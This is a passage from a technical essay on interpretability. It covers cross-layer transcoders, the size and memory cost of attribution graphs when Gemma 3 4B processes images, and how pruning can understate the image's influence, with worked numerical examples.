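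### Repetition across the image

Suppose twenty image positions show an otter's fur, and the per-layer transcoders of layers 3, 4 and 5 each have a fur feature that is active at all twenty. A cross-layer transcoder might represent the fur with a single feature that reads at layer 3 and writes to all three layers.

| | Fur features in the dictionary | Fur nodes in the graph | Possible edges between fur nodes |
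|---|---|---|---|
| Per-layer transcoders | 3 | 60 | 1,200 |
| CLT | 1 | 20 | 0 |

The CLT reduces the 60 nodes to 20, one for each position. It also removes the 1,200 edges between layers (three pairs of layers with 20 × 20 pairs of positions each), because features that read at the same layer can't affect each other. Adding up a feature's nodes over all positions would leave only one, but that works just as well with per-layer transcoders.

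Yang and colleagues don't say whether their near-duplicates were in different layers. Some may have been in the same layer, for example one feature for wet fur and another for dry fur. This is called feature splitting, and it also happens in CLTs. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "during" and looked for a CLT feature active on all of them. They found none, and the features became more specific as the CLT grew. Yang and colleagues used 163,840 features per layer, so splitting is a plausible cause of at least some of their duplicates.

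Attention limits what a CLT can merge across layers. A feature that reads at layer 3 can use only what its own position contains at that layer. If a position contains only a brown texture at layer 3, attention in layer 4 may bring in information from the otter's face, which leads the MLP there to add "animal fur". No feature reading that position at layer 3 could have predicted this. Merging works when the later MLP outputs follow from what was already at the position, such as the word "Copenhagen". Gemma's image tokens can exchange information in every layer, so their later MLP outputs may depend more on other positions.

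### Twenty-five billion parameters

Take a modest dictionary for Gemma 3 4B, with 16,384 features in each of the 34 layers and a stream 2,560 numbers wide. The 595 decoder matrices of a CLT would then contain this many parameters:

$$\frac{34 \times 35}{2} \times 16{,}384 \times 2{,}560 \approx 25.0 \text{ billion}$$

| | Per-layer transcoders | CLT |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder parameters | 1.4 billion | 1.4 billion |
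| Decoder parameters | 1.4 billion | 25.0 billion |
| Total | 2.9 billion | 26.4 billion |

Training also requires storing gradients and two running averages for every parameter. At four bytes per number, training the CLT would take about 420 gigabytes of memory, which exceeds the combined capacity of five H100 processors. With as many features as Yang and colleagues used, the CLT's decoders alone would have 250 billion parameters.

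It would be fairer to compare the two kinds of transcoder at the same number of parameters. The per-layer transcoders that Yang and colleagues trained have about 28.5 billion parameters, slightly more than this CLT, but ten times as many features. The comparison then depends on whether one cross-layer feature is as useful as nine or ten per-layer features.

Ameisen and colleagues found that, with equal training compute, cross-layer transcoders did better than per-layer ones on some measures and about equally well on others. However, their model has only 17 MLPs, so an average cross-layer feature had five times as many parameters as a per-layer feature. In Gemma 3 4B the ratio would be 9.25. In a deeper model, each cross-layer feature has to replace more duplicate per-layer features to justify its extra parameters.

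### Making training affordable

*CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit et al., 2026) describes an open-source library that deals with the main bottlenecks. The library divides the features among several processors. Each processor computes what its features contribute to the reconstruction, and the library then adds these contributions together.

The library also skips inactive features when decoding. Multiplying by a full decoder matrix takes the same time whether 50 features are active or 50,000, so when few are active, it is faster to look up their vectors and add them. With a dictionary 32 times the width of the stream, the lookup is faster below about 100 active features per position, a level training reached after a third of the run.

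Storage is another problem, because training uses the inputs and outputs of every MLP. For 300 million tokens of Llama-3.2-1B, a small text model, compression reduced the stored activations from about 20 terabytes to about 4. Part of the saving comes from rounding the activations to eight bits, which introduces an error of 12.5 percent. Gemma 3 4B has about 2.7 times as many numbers to store per token.

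Draye and colleagues trained a CLT for Llama-3.2-1B in 17 hours on eight H100s, with 65,536 features in each of its 16 layers. By the same calculation as above, it has about 20 billion parameters, so the CLT for Gemma 3 4B would be 30 percent larger. If training time grows in proportion to parameters and tokens, training it on 500 million tokens would take about 290 processor-hours, compared with the 480 or so that Yang and colleagues used for their per-layer transcoders. A small CLT for Gemma 3 4B looks feasible, though it might not be good enough. The CLTs from this library explain 70 to 80 percent of the variance, which is an FVU of 0.2 to 0.3. Damianos and colleagues report an FVU of 0.049 for their per-layer transcoders, although on a different model and different data.

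McDougall and colleagues used similar methods for Gemma Scope 2 and also started their CLTs from finished single-layer transcoders. At first they combined the features from all layers, but this gave them many features for the same concept. They then went through the layers from the bottom up. Whenever they picked a feature, they marked its closest matches in later layers to avoid picking them too.

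The same matching could show how many of the visual duplicates in Gemma 3 4B lie in different layers. Yang and colleagues have released their transcoders, so this would not require training a CLT first. But the matching measures similarity as the dot product of the earlier feature's decoder vector and the later feature's encoder vector, which reflects how strongly the earlier feature activates the later one. A "Denmark" feature that responds to "Copenhagen" could therefore score highly without being a duplicate.

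Ameisen and colleagues suggest a design with fewer parameters, in which all features share one linear map from each layer to each later one. Each feature would then need only one decoder vector of its own. For Gemma 3 4B, the 561 shared maps and the ordinary decoders would have 5.1 billion parameters instead of 25 billion. Ameisen and colleagues had not tested whether the design preserves most of the benefit.

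### Which models have one

Gemma Scope 2 has CLTs only for the 270M and 1B versions of Gemma 3, neither of which takes images. The model card by McDougall and colleagues for the 4B dictionaries lists a folder of CLTs, but the folder list probably comes from a shared template, since according to the same card CLTs exist for the two small models.

For the 4B model, McDougall and colleagues provide crosscoders, which use shared features to reconstruct the residual stream at layers 9, 17, 22 and 29. They were trained on text and can't replace MLPs, but they might give a first indication of whether features at image positions persist across these layers.

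Others have published CLTs for slightly larger text models. Neuronpedia hosts one for Gemma 2 2B by Hanna and Piotrowski, and bluelightai's *Qwen3 Cross-layer Transcoders* covers the 0.6B and 1.7B versions of Qwen3. For a vision-language model, KokosDev's *Sparse Transcoders for Qwen2.5-VL-7B* provides 28 transcoders, one for each layer of the language model. It isn't a CLT, although KokosDev advertises a "cross-layer predictive architecture".

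### Cross-layer transcoders on CLIP

The most relevant experiment is in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, where Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues trained CLTs for two 12-layer versions of CLIP's image encoder. ViT-B/32 divides an image into 32 × 32-pixel patches, and ViT-B/16 into 16 × 16-pixel patches. Both encoders also have a position, the CLS token, that collects information about the whole image. To classify a picture, CLIP compares the final vector at this position with vectors for the category names. This is called zero-shot classification because CLIP has had no training on those particular categories.

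The CLTs reconstructed the MLP outputs fairly well, with R² (1 minus the FVU) mostly between 0.89 and 0.95 when averaged over layers, and a low of 0.85. For ViT-B/32 on CIFAR-100, the best CLT reached at least 0.96 in the first and last layers but dropped to about 0.86 around layers 7 to 9. Reconstruction was usually better for ViT-B/16. Chatzoudis and colleagues suggest that its smaller patches each contain less information and are therefore easier to describe.

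They then replaced the MLPs of ViT-B/32 at all positions and measured how often it still chose the right category. Both kinds of transcoder used top-k with k = 128:

| Images | Original | Last 5 layers, per-layer | Last 5 layers, CLT | All 12 layers, per-layer | All 12 layers, CLT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 61.7% | 61.1% | 62.1% | 53.9% | 51.1% |
| COCO | 43.1% | 43.0% | 43.1% | 39.5% | 39.1% |
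| ImageNet-100 | 80.4% | 80.0% | 80.4% | 70.1% | 68.9% |

With all layers replaced, the CLT did slightly worse than the per-layer transcoders on all three datasets, despite having 6.5 times as many decoder parameters. It did slightly better when only the last five layers were replaced, but it had an advantage there. Unlike a per-layer transcoder's, its reconstructions also drew on features from the first seven layers, which still received the original model's exact activations. Some of the differences are small enough to be due to chance.

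Replacing late layers is an easy test for patches. No information can move from a patch to the CLS token after the last attention block, so the last MLP's output at the patches doesn't affect the answer, and replacing it left accuracy on CIFAR-100 exactly the same. The early layers are a harder test, and most of the damage there came from replacing the MLPs at the patches. When Chatzoudis and colleagues replaced the MLPs only at the CLS token, accuracy stayed within a fraction of a point of the original, even with all 12 layers replaced. However, about 10 percent of the individual predictions on CIFAR-100 changed in that condition, with gains and losses cancelling out.

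The losses depend on the encoder and the dictionary. With JumpReLU features on ViT-B/16, replacing everything lowered ImageNet-100 accuracy only from 84.3 to 83.1 percent. Chatzoudis and colleagues don't report a result for per-layer transcoders in this setting, so it isn't clear that the small loss is due to the cross-layer design.

### Patches rely on their own layer

Chatzoudis and colleagues also measured how much the features of each layer contribute to a reconstruction. If $c_{i\to j}$ is the contribution from layer $i$ to the reconstruction $\hat{y}_j$ of layer $j$, its share at one position is

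$$\frac{c_{i\to j}\cdot \hat{y}_j}{\lVert \hat{y}_j\rVert^2}$$

For example, if a layer's own features contribute (3, 1) and features from earlier layers contribute (1, −1), the reconstruction is (4, 0). The shares are 75 percent (12/16) and 25 percent (4/16). The shares always add up to 1, though individual shares can be negative.

At patch positions, features from the same layer contributed most of each reconstruction. Neighbouring layers contributed a modest amount, and the first layer contributed a small but lasting share. At the CLS token, the contributions were spread over many layers. If patch features rarely write far beyond their own layer, most of a CLT's additional decoder matrices do little to help reconstruct patches.

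The local pattern in patches probably arises because patches exchange information in every layer, so features that read early can't predict what later MLPs will add. Top-k may also contribute, because it didn't encourage the CLT to merge features. It kept 128 features active in every layer, whether or not an earlier layer's features had already captured the same information. But top-k can't be the whole explanation, because patches showed the same pattern with JumpReLU, where the training penalty favors fewer active features.

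Gemma's image tokens also exchange information in both directions, so they might behave like CLIP's patches. But CLIP's encoder builds its description of the picture from pixels, layer by layer, while Gemma 3 4B's language model receives a description that SigLIP has already built. If the language model mostly carries that description along, its features could persist over many more layers, and a CLT would have more repeated features to merge. However, Venhoff and colleagues found that image tokens in Gemma 2 gradually become more like text, which suggests that their features change with depth.

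The CLS token may be a better guide to the text positions in Gemma because, like the words of a question, it collects visual information through attention. A CLT for a vision-language model might therefore simplify the graph more at the text positions than at the image positions. This is speculative, since the CLS token belongs to a much shallower network and is never used to produce a word. In the CLIP experiments, each CLT was also trained and tested on a single dataset, whereas a CLT for Gemma would need one dictionary for both images and text.

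### Skipped steps

A merged feature makes the graph simpler but can also make it wrong. Ameisen and colleagues point out that in their per-layer graph for the Copenhagen prompt, features for Copenhagen and Denmark activate each other over several layers. The CLT graph doesn't show this exchange, so if it also happens in the original model, the CLT has left out part of the mechanism.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits*, which also appeared at ICML 2026, demonstrates the problem in a small network whose correct circuit is known. The researchers set its weights by hand to compute (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR means that exactly one of two inputs is true. The first layer computes the two XORs, and the second layer combines them. They then trained a CLT on all 16 possible inputs. It reproduced every output exactly without using any second-layer features.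 Instead, four first-layer features each detected one of the input combinations that make the expression true and wrote the final answer directly into the second layer's output.

The CLT graph would suggest that the final answer doesn't depend on the two XORs. In the original network it does, and blocking the connection between the two layers ruins the answer. Per-layer transcoders can't skip this step, because a first-layer feature can't write to the second MLP's output. However, earlier work has found that they misrepresent computations in other ways.

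The sparsity penalty encourages the shortcut. In the form that Ameisen and colleagues use, one active feature costs

$$\tanh\left(c\,\lVert W_{\text{dec}}\rVert\, a\right)$$

multiplied by a constant, where $a$ is the activation, $c$ is another constant and $W_{\text{dec}}$ contains all of the feature's decoder vectors joined end to end. Let $c$ and $a$ be 1 and every decoder vector have length 1. Two features that write to one layer each cost 2 × tanh(1) ≈ 1.52. One feature that writes to both layers has a joined length of √2 and costs tanh(√2) ≈ 0.89. This discount is what makes a CLT merge duplicates, and it applies equally when the second feature was a separate step in the computation.

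Changing how the penalty measures length may not solve this. A commenter on the essay had trained CLTs for Qwen3 using the sum of the decoder vectors' lengths instead, and saw little difference in how active features were distributed over the layers. With that change, the merged feature in the example would have a penalty of tanh(2) ≈ 0.96, still much less than 1.52. Because tanh never exceeds 1, a strongly active feature gets nearly the same penalty however many layers it writes to.

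It is harder to tell how often CLTs skip steps in real language models. In GPT-2, the first layer of the researchers' CLT often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while per-layer transcoders had similar numbers across layers. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all direct contributions to the output in CLT graphs came from the first two layers, while with per-layer transcoders they were spread fairly evenly. These results fit the objection, but a CLT that correctly merged duplicates into their earliest layer would produce the same pattern. The researchers call this evidence indirect.

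They also found features in per-layer transcoders for Gemma 2 2B that responded to a range of prompts and could steer the model, but had no counterpart in the CLT. Another commenter replied that this particular CLT might have missed them. Training several CLTs on the same model would help settle this, because a systematic bias should make them all miss the same kind of feature.

Attention between image positions limits which steps a CLT can skip, because a CLT can only skip steps that follow from what a single position already contains. If the model recognises an otter by combining fur at one position with whiskers at another, a feature that reads the fur before the two are combined can't skip ahead to "otter". Attention limits the merging of duplicates for the same reason. A CLT can still skip steps at positions that already contain all the information needed. For instance, a feature for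 "hand" might write "five" directly into later layers, even if the model had first compared this with the number of fingers in the picture. Someone tracing a miscounted hand would then miss the comparison. To check such a direct connection, a researcher could change the suspected intermediate step in the original model and see whether the answer changes.

One compromise would be to let each feature write only to its own layer and the next three. With 16,384 features per layer, Gemma 3 4B would then need 130 decoder matrices with 5.5 billion parameters in total, about a fifth of what a full CLT needs. A chain of seven identical features would shrink to two. On CLIP's patches, where most contributions stay close to their own layer, this design should lose little compared with a full CLT. The loss on Gemma's image tokens would depend on how many layers their features persist through.

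## How large does the graph become with hundreds of image tokens?

For a prompt of ten text tokens, the attribution graph of Gemma 3 4B can contain about 16,000 features. Adding one image raises this to about 434,000 and multiplies the number of possible edges by more than a thousand. A graph of that size requires too much computation to build in full, so Yang and colleagues limited theirs to 7,500 features, less than 2 percent of those that can be active.

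### Counting the nodes

The transcoders in that work keep up to 48 features active at each position in each of the 34 layers. The number of feature nodes is therefore at most

$$10 \times 34 \times 48 = 16{,}320 \quad \text{for the text}$$

$$256 \times 34 \times 48 = 417{,}792 \quad \text{for the image}$$

Every layer also has one error node per position, and every token has an embedding node:

| Node | Ten text tokens | One image | Both |
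|---|---|---|---|
| Feature | 16,320 | 417,792 | 434,112 |
| Error | 340 | 8,704 | 9,044 |
| Embedding | 10 | 256 | 266 |
| Output | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 16,680 | 426,752 | 443,432 |

A feature gets a node only where it is active, so the size of the dictionary doesn't matter here. Damianos and colleagues used a quarter as many features per layer but allowed 64 to be active, so an image can add as many as 557,056 feature nodes to their graphs, a third more.

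These numbers are upper limits. A top-k transcoder first sets negative values to zero, so fewer than k features are active when fewer than k values are positive. On 10,000 examples from Flickr30K, a collection of captioned photographs, Damianos and colleagues found that common tokens activated an average of 35.4 features per layer and rare tokens 49.4, out of a possible 64. They sorted the tokens by frequency, which suggests that these averages describe words, so image tokens may be closer to the limit or further from it.

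The number of error nodes can also be slightly lower, by 136. Google did not train the Gemma Scope 2 transcoders for the chat versions of Gemma 3 on the four fixed tokens that begin every prompt. Decode Research's *Releases*, the version notes for the circuit-tracer library, reports that the software sets the error nodes at those positions to zero for this reason.

### Counting the edges

An edge between two features has to lead from a lower layer to a higher one, and 34 layers form 34 × 33 / 2 = 561 such pairs. If the image comes before the text, the possible edges between features are:

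| From | To | Calculation | Possible edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | Image | 561 × (256 × 48)² | 84.7 billion |
| Image | Text | 561 × (256 × 48) × (10 × 48) | 3.3 billion |
| Text | Text | 561 × 55 × 48² | 0.07 billion |

The 55 in the last row is the number of source-destination pairs among ten text tokens when the source can't come later than the destination. No edges lead from the text back to the image.

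Adding the image multiplies the number of features by 26.6 and the number of possible edges by about 1,240. Most of the increase in edges occurs because their number grows with the square of the number of nodes, and 26.6² is about 708. The rest comes from bidirectional attention, which lets any image position send information to any other.

About 96 percent of the possible edges connect image-token nodes to each other, and a researcher could reuse this part of the graph for other questions about the same image. Many of these edges are presumably close to zero, but a researcher has to compute each one to find out.

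### Memory

The usual way to represent a graph in a computer is an adjacency matrix, a table with one row and one column for every node. At four bytes per number, the matrix for the full graph would need

$$443{,}432^2 \times 4 \text{ bytes} \approx 790 \text{ GB}$$

The same matrix for the ten text tokens alone needs 1.1 GB. More than half of the entries are always zero because edges only lead upwards, but storing just the possible edges of the full graph would still take about 360 GB, plus the space needed to identify each edge. Yang and colleagues ran the attribution with two-byte numbers, which would halve these sizes, but about 180 GB is still more than the 80 GB of memory on an H100 processor.

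Text graphs have this problem too. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced the library, notes that the number of active features grows in proportion to the length of the input and that the matrix can become "prohibitively large". The library therefore lets users limit the number of features, which it picks by their estimated influence on the output. Hanna and Ameisen set the limit to 7,500 for their text graphs, and Yang and colleagues used the same limit for images.

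The limit applies only to features, so all the error and embedding nodes remain at this stage. The graph of the image question has 7,500 + 9,044 + 266 + 10 = 16,820 nodes, and its matrix needs 1.1 GB. That is almost exactly the size of the complete graph for ten text tokens, but more than half of the nodes are now error nodes.

Finding the 7,500 features takes more memory than storing them. Each backward pass gives the edges from all 434,112 active features to one target, and the program can't discard a source until it has computed that source's influence. A full table of these edges, with a row for each of the 7,500 features and ten outputs, would have 7,510 × 443,432 entries and need 13.3 GB. This fits on an H100, but the table for an image with six times as many tokens would need about as much memory as the H100 has.

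The transcoders that Yang and colleagues trained would also take up about 57 GB at two bytes per parameter. By default, circuit-tracer leaves the decoders on disk and loads them only when needed, so a model with its transcoders takes up about as much memory as the model alone. For the image question, the decoder vectors of all the active features add up to at most 2.2 GB. Hanna and colleagues recommend at least 15 GB of processor memory for Gemma 2 2B and up to 40 GB for larger models, but this advice is for text.

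### Time

Yang and colleagues needed 20 minutes on one H100 to compute the graph for a simple question about an image. For text, Hanna and Ameisen report times from a few seconds with the smallest Qwen3 model to a minute or two with the 14-billion-parameter one. That larger model is more than three times the size of Gemma 3 4B.

The number of targets can't explain this difference. Both groups limited their graphs to 7,500 features and ten outputs, so neither had to compute incoming edges for more than 7,510 nodes. But with an image, each backward pass has to cover hundreds of positions and compute edges from hundreds of thousands of sources.

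Longer inputs also make it harder to process many targets at once. The default is 256 targets per batch, according to PyPI's *circuit-tracer*, the entry for a version of the library in Python's public package index. Each target needs its own gradient at every position. At two bytes per number, the gradients of one batch at a single layer take up

$$256 \times 266 \times 2{,}560 \times 2 \text{ bytes} \approx 349 \text{ MB}$$

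compared with 13 MB for ten text tokens. If the memory runs out, the user has to choose smaller batches or move parts of the model off the processor, and both slow the calculation down.

It isn't clear how much of the 20 minutes is due to the image. Yang and colleagues had to extend the library to handle images, and their version may have been less efficient than the original. Timing Gemma 3 4B on the same machine with and without an image would show how much time the image adds.

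If the time is proportional to the number of targets, computing the incoming edges of all 434,112 features would take about 58 times as long, or 19 hours. Even with the limit, each output token needs its own graph, so the two graphs for "sea" and "otter" would take 40 minutes, and a caption of twenty tokens would take almost seven hours. Working out what the features mean takes longer than computing the graphs.

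Online tools have had even tighter limits. Neuronpedia, a website where anyone can make attribution graphs without programming, added Qwen3-4B in August 2025. Lin (2025) explained in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* that prompts for this model could have at most 64 tokens until the site used memory more efficiently. A single Gemma 3 image has 256 tokens, four times that limit. Graphs were hard to read even for much shorter prompts, so the site added horizontal scrolling for prompts of more than 16 tokens. At the same spacing, the graph for one image would be sixteen screens wide.

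### Other models, several images and video

The number of image tokens varies a lot between models. The following table shows how large the graph would be for Gemma 3, Gemma 4 and LLaVA-MORE, the model on which Naghashyar and colleagues trained their SAEs. To isolate the effect of the image tokens, the table uses 34 layers, 48 active features and ten text tokens throughout, although the models differ in their number of layers.

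| Input | Image tokens | Active features | Share within the limit of 7,500 | Full matrix | Matrix with the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4, smallest budget | 70 | 130,560 | 5.7% | 71 GB | 0.4 GB |
| Gemma 3, one image | 256 | 434,112 | 1.7% | 790 GB | 1.1 GB |
| LLaVA-MORE, one image | 575 | 954,720 | 0.8% | 3.8 TB | 3.1 GB |
| Gemma 3, four images | 1,024 | 1,687,488 | 0.4% | 11.9 TB | 7.6 GB |
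| Gemma 4, largest budget | 1,120 | 1,844,160 | 0.4% | 14.2 TB | 8.9 GB |
| 60 video frames of 256 tokens | 15,360 | 25,083,840 | 0.03% | 2,600 TB | 1.2 TB |

A single photograph can also belong in the four-image row if Gemma 3 splits it into crops to read small print. With Gemma 4, a researcher could choose a small token budget to keep the graph manageable, but the model might then be unable to read the print, and the graph would trace a different answer.

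Four images have ten times as many possible edges between image features as one image does. Each image has its own set of internal edges, which makes four sets. Information can also pass from each image to every later one, which adds six more sets.

The last row corresponds to a minute of video at one frame per second. Limiting the number of features no longer keeps the graph small here, because the graph also has more than half a million error nodes. Most of the matrix's 1.2 TB would be wasted, since error and embedding nodes have no incoming edges and their rows contain only zeros. Without those rows, the matrix would shrink to about 16 GB. The harder problem is that the graph would keep only 7,500 of more than 25 million features, or about one in 3,300.

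### Could the transcoders produce fewer nodes?

Lowering k is the most direct way to shrink the graph. With 12 active features per position instead of 48, an image would add about 104,000 feature nodes, and the number of possible edges between features would fall by a factor of 16. But the reconstruction would probably get worse, which would leave more of the explanation in error nodes.

Experiments on text also suggest that pruning a larger graph is a better way to get a small one than using a very sparse transcoder. The review of circuit tracing introduced by Lindsey and colleagues compared transcoders with different numbers of active features, pruning their graphs by different amounts. For a given final size, the best results came from transcoders with about five to ten times as many active features as the finished graph should have. Yang and colleagues' final graphs usually had fewer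 than 2,000 features, down from 434,112, a reduction by a factor of more than 200. The five-to-ten range comes mainly from GPT-2, a small text model, and the best factor for images could be quite different because neighbouring image tokens often repeat the same information.

A cross-layer transcoder wouldn't necessarily shrink the graph either. The usual top-k version keeps k features in each layer, so with k = 48 it would produce the same 417,792 feature nodes for an image, even if a few early features could replace many later ones. The review describes an alternative that picks the strongest features from all layers together. If the cross-layer features did replace duplicates, one could then lower the total number of features per position without deciding in advance which layers need fewer.

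Another variant in the review, BatchTopK, fixes the average number of active features over a batch of tokens instead of the number at each position. This seems well suited to images, because simple patches could use few features and leave more for detailed ones. In early tests on text, it performed about as well as ordinary top-k. The graph would shrink for simple pictures but could grow for very detailed ones.

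## What does pruning do to the account of the image?

Pruning removes weak nodes and edges from an attribution graph so that a person can read the rest. With the settings Yang and colleagues used for Gemma 3 4B, pruning probably makes the image look less important than it was, because visual evidence may be spread over many weak nodes, which are removed first. Neither group that traced the model measured the size of this effect.

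### How influence is calculated

The pruning algorithm ranks nodes by their influence on the output, which includes indirect paths as well as direct edges. Ameisen and colleagues calculate it in four steps:

1. Replace every edge weight with its absolute value.
2. Divide the weights of the edges entering each node by their sum, so that each node's inputs add up to 1. The results form a matrix $A$, with a row for each target and a column for each source.
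3. Add up the paths between each pair of nodes. The strength of a path is the product of its edges, so $A$ contains the paths with one edge, $A^2$ those with two, and so on:

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I-A)^{-1} - I$$

4. Average the rows of $B$ that belong to output nodes, weighting each by the probability $p_o$ of its token:

$$\text{influence}(s) = \sum_o p_o\,B_{o,s}$$

The sum in step 3 is finite because no path in Gemma 3 4B has more than 35 edges, but computing the inverse is faster than adding up the powers.

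For example, take a graph with a single output node, which gets 80 percent of its input from a text feature and 20 percent from an image feature. The influences are as follows:

| Node | Its own inputs | Influence on the output |
|---|---|---|
| Text feature | 50% image feature, 50% word | 0.8 |
| Image feature | 75% image token, 25% error node | 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6 |
| Image token | None | 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45 |
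| Word | None | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 |
| Error node | None | 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15 |

The image feature has a weak direct edge to the output, but it gains another 0.4 of influence through the text feature. The last three influences add up to 1 because every backward path ends at a token or an error node.

On text, influence is a reasonable guide to which features matter. Ameisen and colleagues removed each feature in the graphs of 20 prompts, one at a time, and measured how much the model's predictions changed. Influence predicted the change best, followed by the feature's direct edge to the output, then activation alone.

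For pairs of features, the rank correlation between influence and the effect of removing the earlier feature was 0.72. Nobody has published the same check for image tokens.

### From 434,000 features to fewer than 2,000

Yang and colleagues reduced their graphs in two stages, first applying the cap of 7,500 features and then two thresholds. They kept the most influential nodes that together accounted for 80 percent of the total influence, and the most influential edges that accounted for 98 percent. The finished graphs usually had fewer than 2,000 features. Spread evenly over 266 positions, that would be seven or eight features per position, out of as many as 1,632.

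These numbers are the default settings of the circuit-tracer library, as listed in PyPI's *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability*, and none of them was chosen for images. The two thresholds come from Ameisen and colleagues, who set them by hand for text and call them arbitrary. On text, these thresholds typically cut the number of nodes by a factor of 10 and the number of edges by a factor of 500.

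The cap can exclude influential features because the program has to choose the 7,500 before it knows their full influence. It works backwards from the output, processing the most influential features first, and counts a feature's influence only along paths whose later steps it has already processed. Suppose that an image feature supplies half the input of 100 intermediate features, each with an influence of 0.001. Its influence through them is 100 × 0.5 × 0.001 = 0.05, which is a lot for one node. But if none of the 100 is influential enough for the program to process, the estimate for the image feature stays at zero. This error is most likely to affect features in the early layers, because their effects pass through the most intermediate steps. Image information probably starts moving to the text in those layers.

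### An example with 260 nodes

The following numbers are invented. A graph has ten text nodes with an influence of 0.05 each and 250 image nodes with an influence of 0.002 each. Text and image therefore have half of the total influence each. Pruning changes this as follows:

| Pruning | Text nodes left | Image nodes left | Image's share of the remaining influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 250 | 50% |
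| Threshold of 0.8 | 10 | 150 | 37.5% |
| Cap of 60 nodes | 10 | 50 | 17% |
| Cap of 60 nodes, then threshold of 0.8 | 9 | 0 | 0% |

The threshold keeps all the text nodes, whose combined influence is 0.5, and adds image nodes until the total reaches 0.8. The cap prunes more because it limits the number of nodes regardless of how much influence the removed nodes have.

The last row shows what can happen when one applies both. In the pseudocode by Ameisen and colleagues, the threshold is a share of the influence in the graph that the function receives, so nodes that the cap has already removed don't count. The 60 remaining nodes have a total influence of 0.6, and 80 percent of that is 0.48. Nine text nodes reach 0.45 and a tenth would exceed the limit, so the image disappears entirely. (A real program would also recalculate the influences after the cap, which this example leaves out.)

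Real image nodes differ in influence. If the model recognises the otter mainly from a few patches on its head, the nodes for those patches will be strong and survive pruning. Damianos and colleagues report that the nouns and adjectives in captions depend on a small subset of image regions, which would make pruning less of a problem. However, they don't give their pruning settings, and a graph that has lost its weak nodes will always seem to depend on a small subset of regions. To find out whether the evidence was that concentrated, one would have to measure the influence of all 256 image positions before pruning.

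### Reading a pruned graph

When many patches have nearly equal influence, tiny differences decide which ones survive pruning. Yang and colleagues used bfloat16, a two-byte format that can round a value by up to about 0.4 percent, which is enough to swap two patches of wet fur in the ranking. If the surviving nodes happen to lie on the left half of the otter, a reader might conclude that the model ignored the right half. Shifting the photograph by a few pixels and tracing it again would show whether the pattern is stable.

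The edges that remain can also be misleading. After removing nodes, the algorithm rescales each node's remaining inputs to add up to 1 again, so a reader can't tell from the rescaled numbers that anything is missing. The invented "sea animal" feature from earlier received 4.0 from twenty image features and 2.4 from one text feature. If pruning removes fifteen of the twenty, the image features contribute 1.0 out of 3.4, and their share falls from 62.5 to 29 percent.

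For the same reason, the model may have computed a feature that is missing from a pruned graph. Pruning could also be why Yang and colleagues found no feature for "six" in their graph of the six-fingered hand. This is easy to check, because running the model with its transcoders gives the full list of active features without building a graph. One could then search that list for features that respond to six objects.

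### Contributions that cancel

Taking absolute values causes a different problem, because it treats a node that suppresses a feature like one that activates it. Suppose a feature receives +1 from a word, +0.1 from each of 30 image nodes and −3 from one other image node. The image contributions cancel, so the feature's preactivation of 1 equals the word's contribution. In absolute values, though, the image accounts for 6 of the total of 7, or 86 percent.

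Pruning makes this worse. Each of the 30 weak nodes supplies only 1.4 percent of the input, so pruning removes them first. That leaves a word that activates the feature and an image node that suppresses it three times as strongly, and a reader would conclude that the image suppresses the feature. Ameisen and colleagues mention setting negative weights to zero as an alternative to taking absolute values. This would remove the suppressing node instead and credit the image with 3 of the 4 units of positive input, or 75 percent, which is also wrong.

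The calculation can't simply keep the signs. If a node's inputs are +5 and −4.9, dividing them by their sum of 0.1 gives +50 and −49, and multiplying such numbers along a path makes them grow out of control. A practical solution is to rank nodes by absolute influence but also report the signed total that image and text positions contribute to each important feature.

### Completeness and replacement scores

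Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of the computation a graph explains. The replacement score is the share of the output's influence that one can trace all the way back to the input tokens. The completeness score is more lenient. It measures what share of each node's input comes from something other than error nodes, and averages this over all nodes, giving more weight to influential ones:

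$$\text{replacement} = \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{tokens}} \text{influence}(i), \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{\sum_t \text{influence}(t)\,(1-\epsilon_t)}{\sum_t \text{influence}(t)}$$

Here $\epsilon_t$ is the share of node $t$'s input that comes from error nodes. The sums in the completeness score cover features and outputs, and an output's influence is its probability. In the small graph at the start, the replacement score is 0.45 + 0.4 = 0.85, and the completeness score is (1 + 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.75) / 2.4, or about 0.94.

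To score a pruned graph, Ameisen and colleagues count the removed nodes as errors. They give these results for a text prompt in which the model completes the acronym of an invented organisation:

| Node threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

The default of 0.8 looks like a sensible compromise for this prompt, since a graph with four times as many nodes explains only 17 points more. The trade-off could be much worse for an image if its evidence is spread over many nodes.

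Neither Yang and colleagues nor Damianos and colleagues report either score, let alone separate values for image and text. Separate values matter because a single score can hide a poor account of the image. In the small graph, all of the word's influence is traceable, but a quarter of the influence ending at the image position is in an error node. In the 260-node example, a cap of 60 keeps all of the text's influence but only 20 percent of the image's, or 60 percent of the total.

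The separate values would be easy to calculate. Every path ends in an image token, a word, an error node at an image position or an error node at a text position, so one can report each group's influence before pruning. After pruning, the removed nodes would form a fifth group. But the split by position isn't quite a split between visual and verbal information, because attention carries information from the image to the text positions, so an error node on the word "this" may well contain information about the otter.

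### Merging nodes across the image

If a fur feature is active at fifty positions, one could add up its influence over all of them before pruning. Suppose that the 250 image nodes in the example are five features at fifty positions each. Each merged feature then has an influence of 0.1, twice that of a text node. A threshold of 0.8 would keep all five image features and six of the ten text nodes, so the graph would be smaller and still include the image. However, merging biases pruning towards the image, since a feature that is active everywhere can accumulate a large influence even if it represents nothing more specific than "this is part of a picture".

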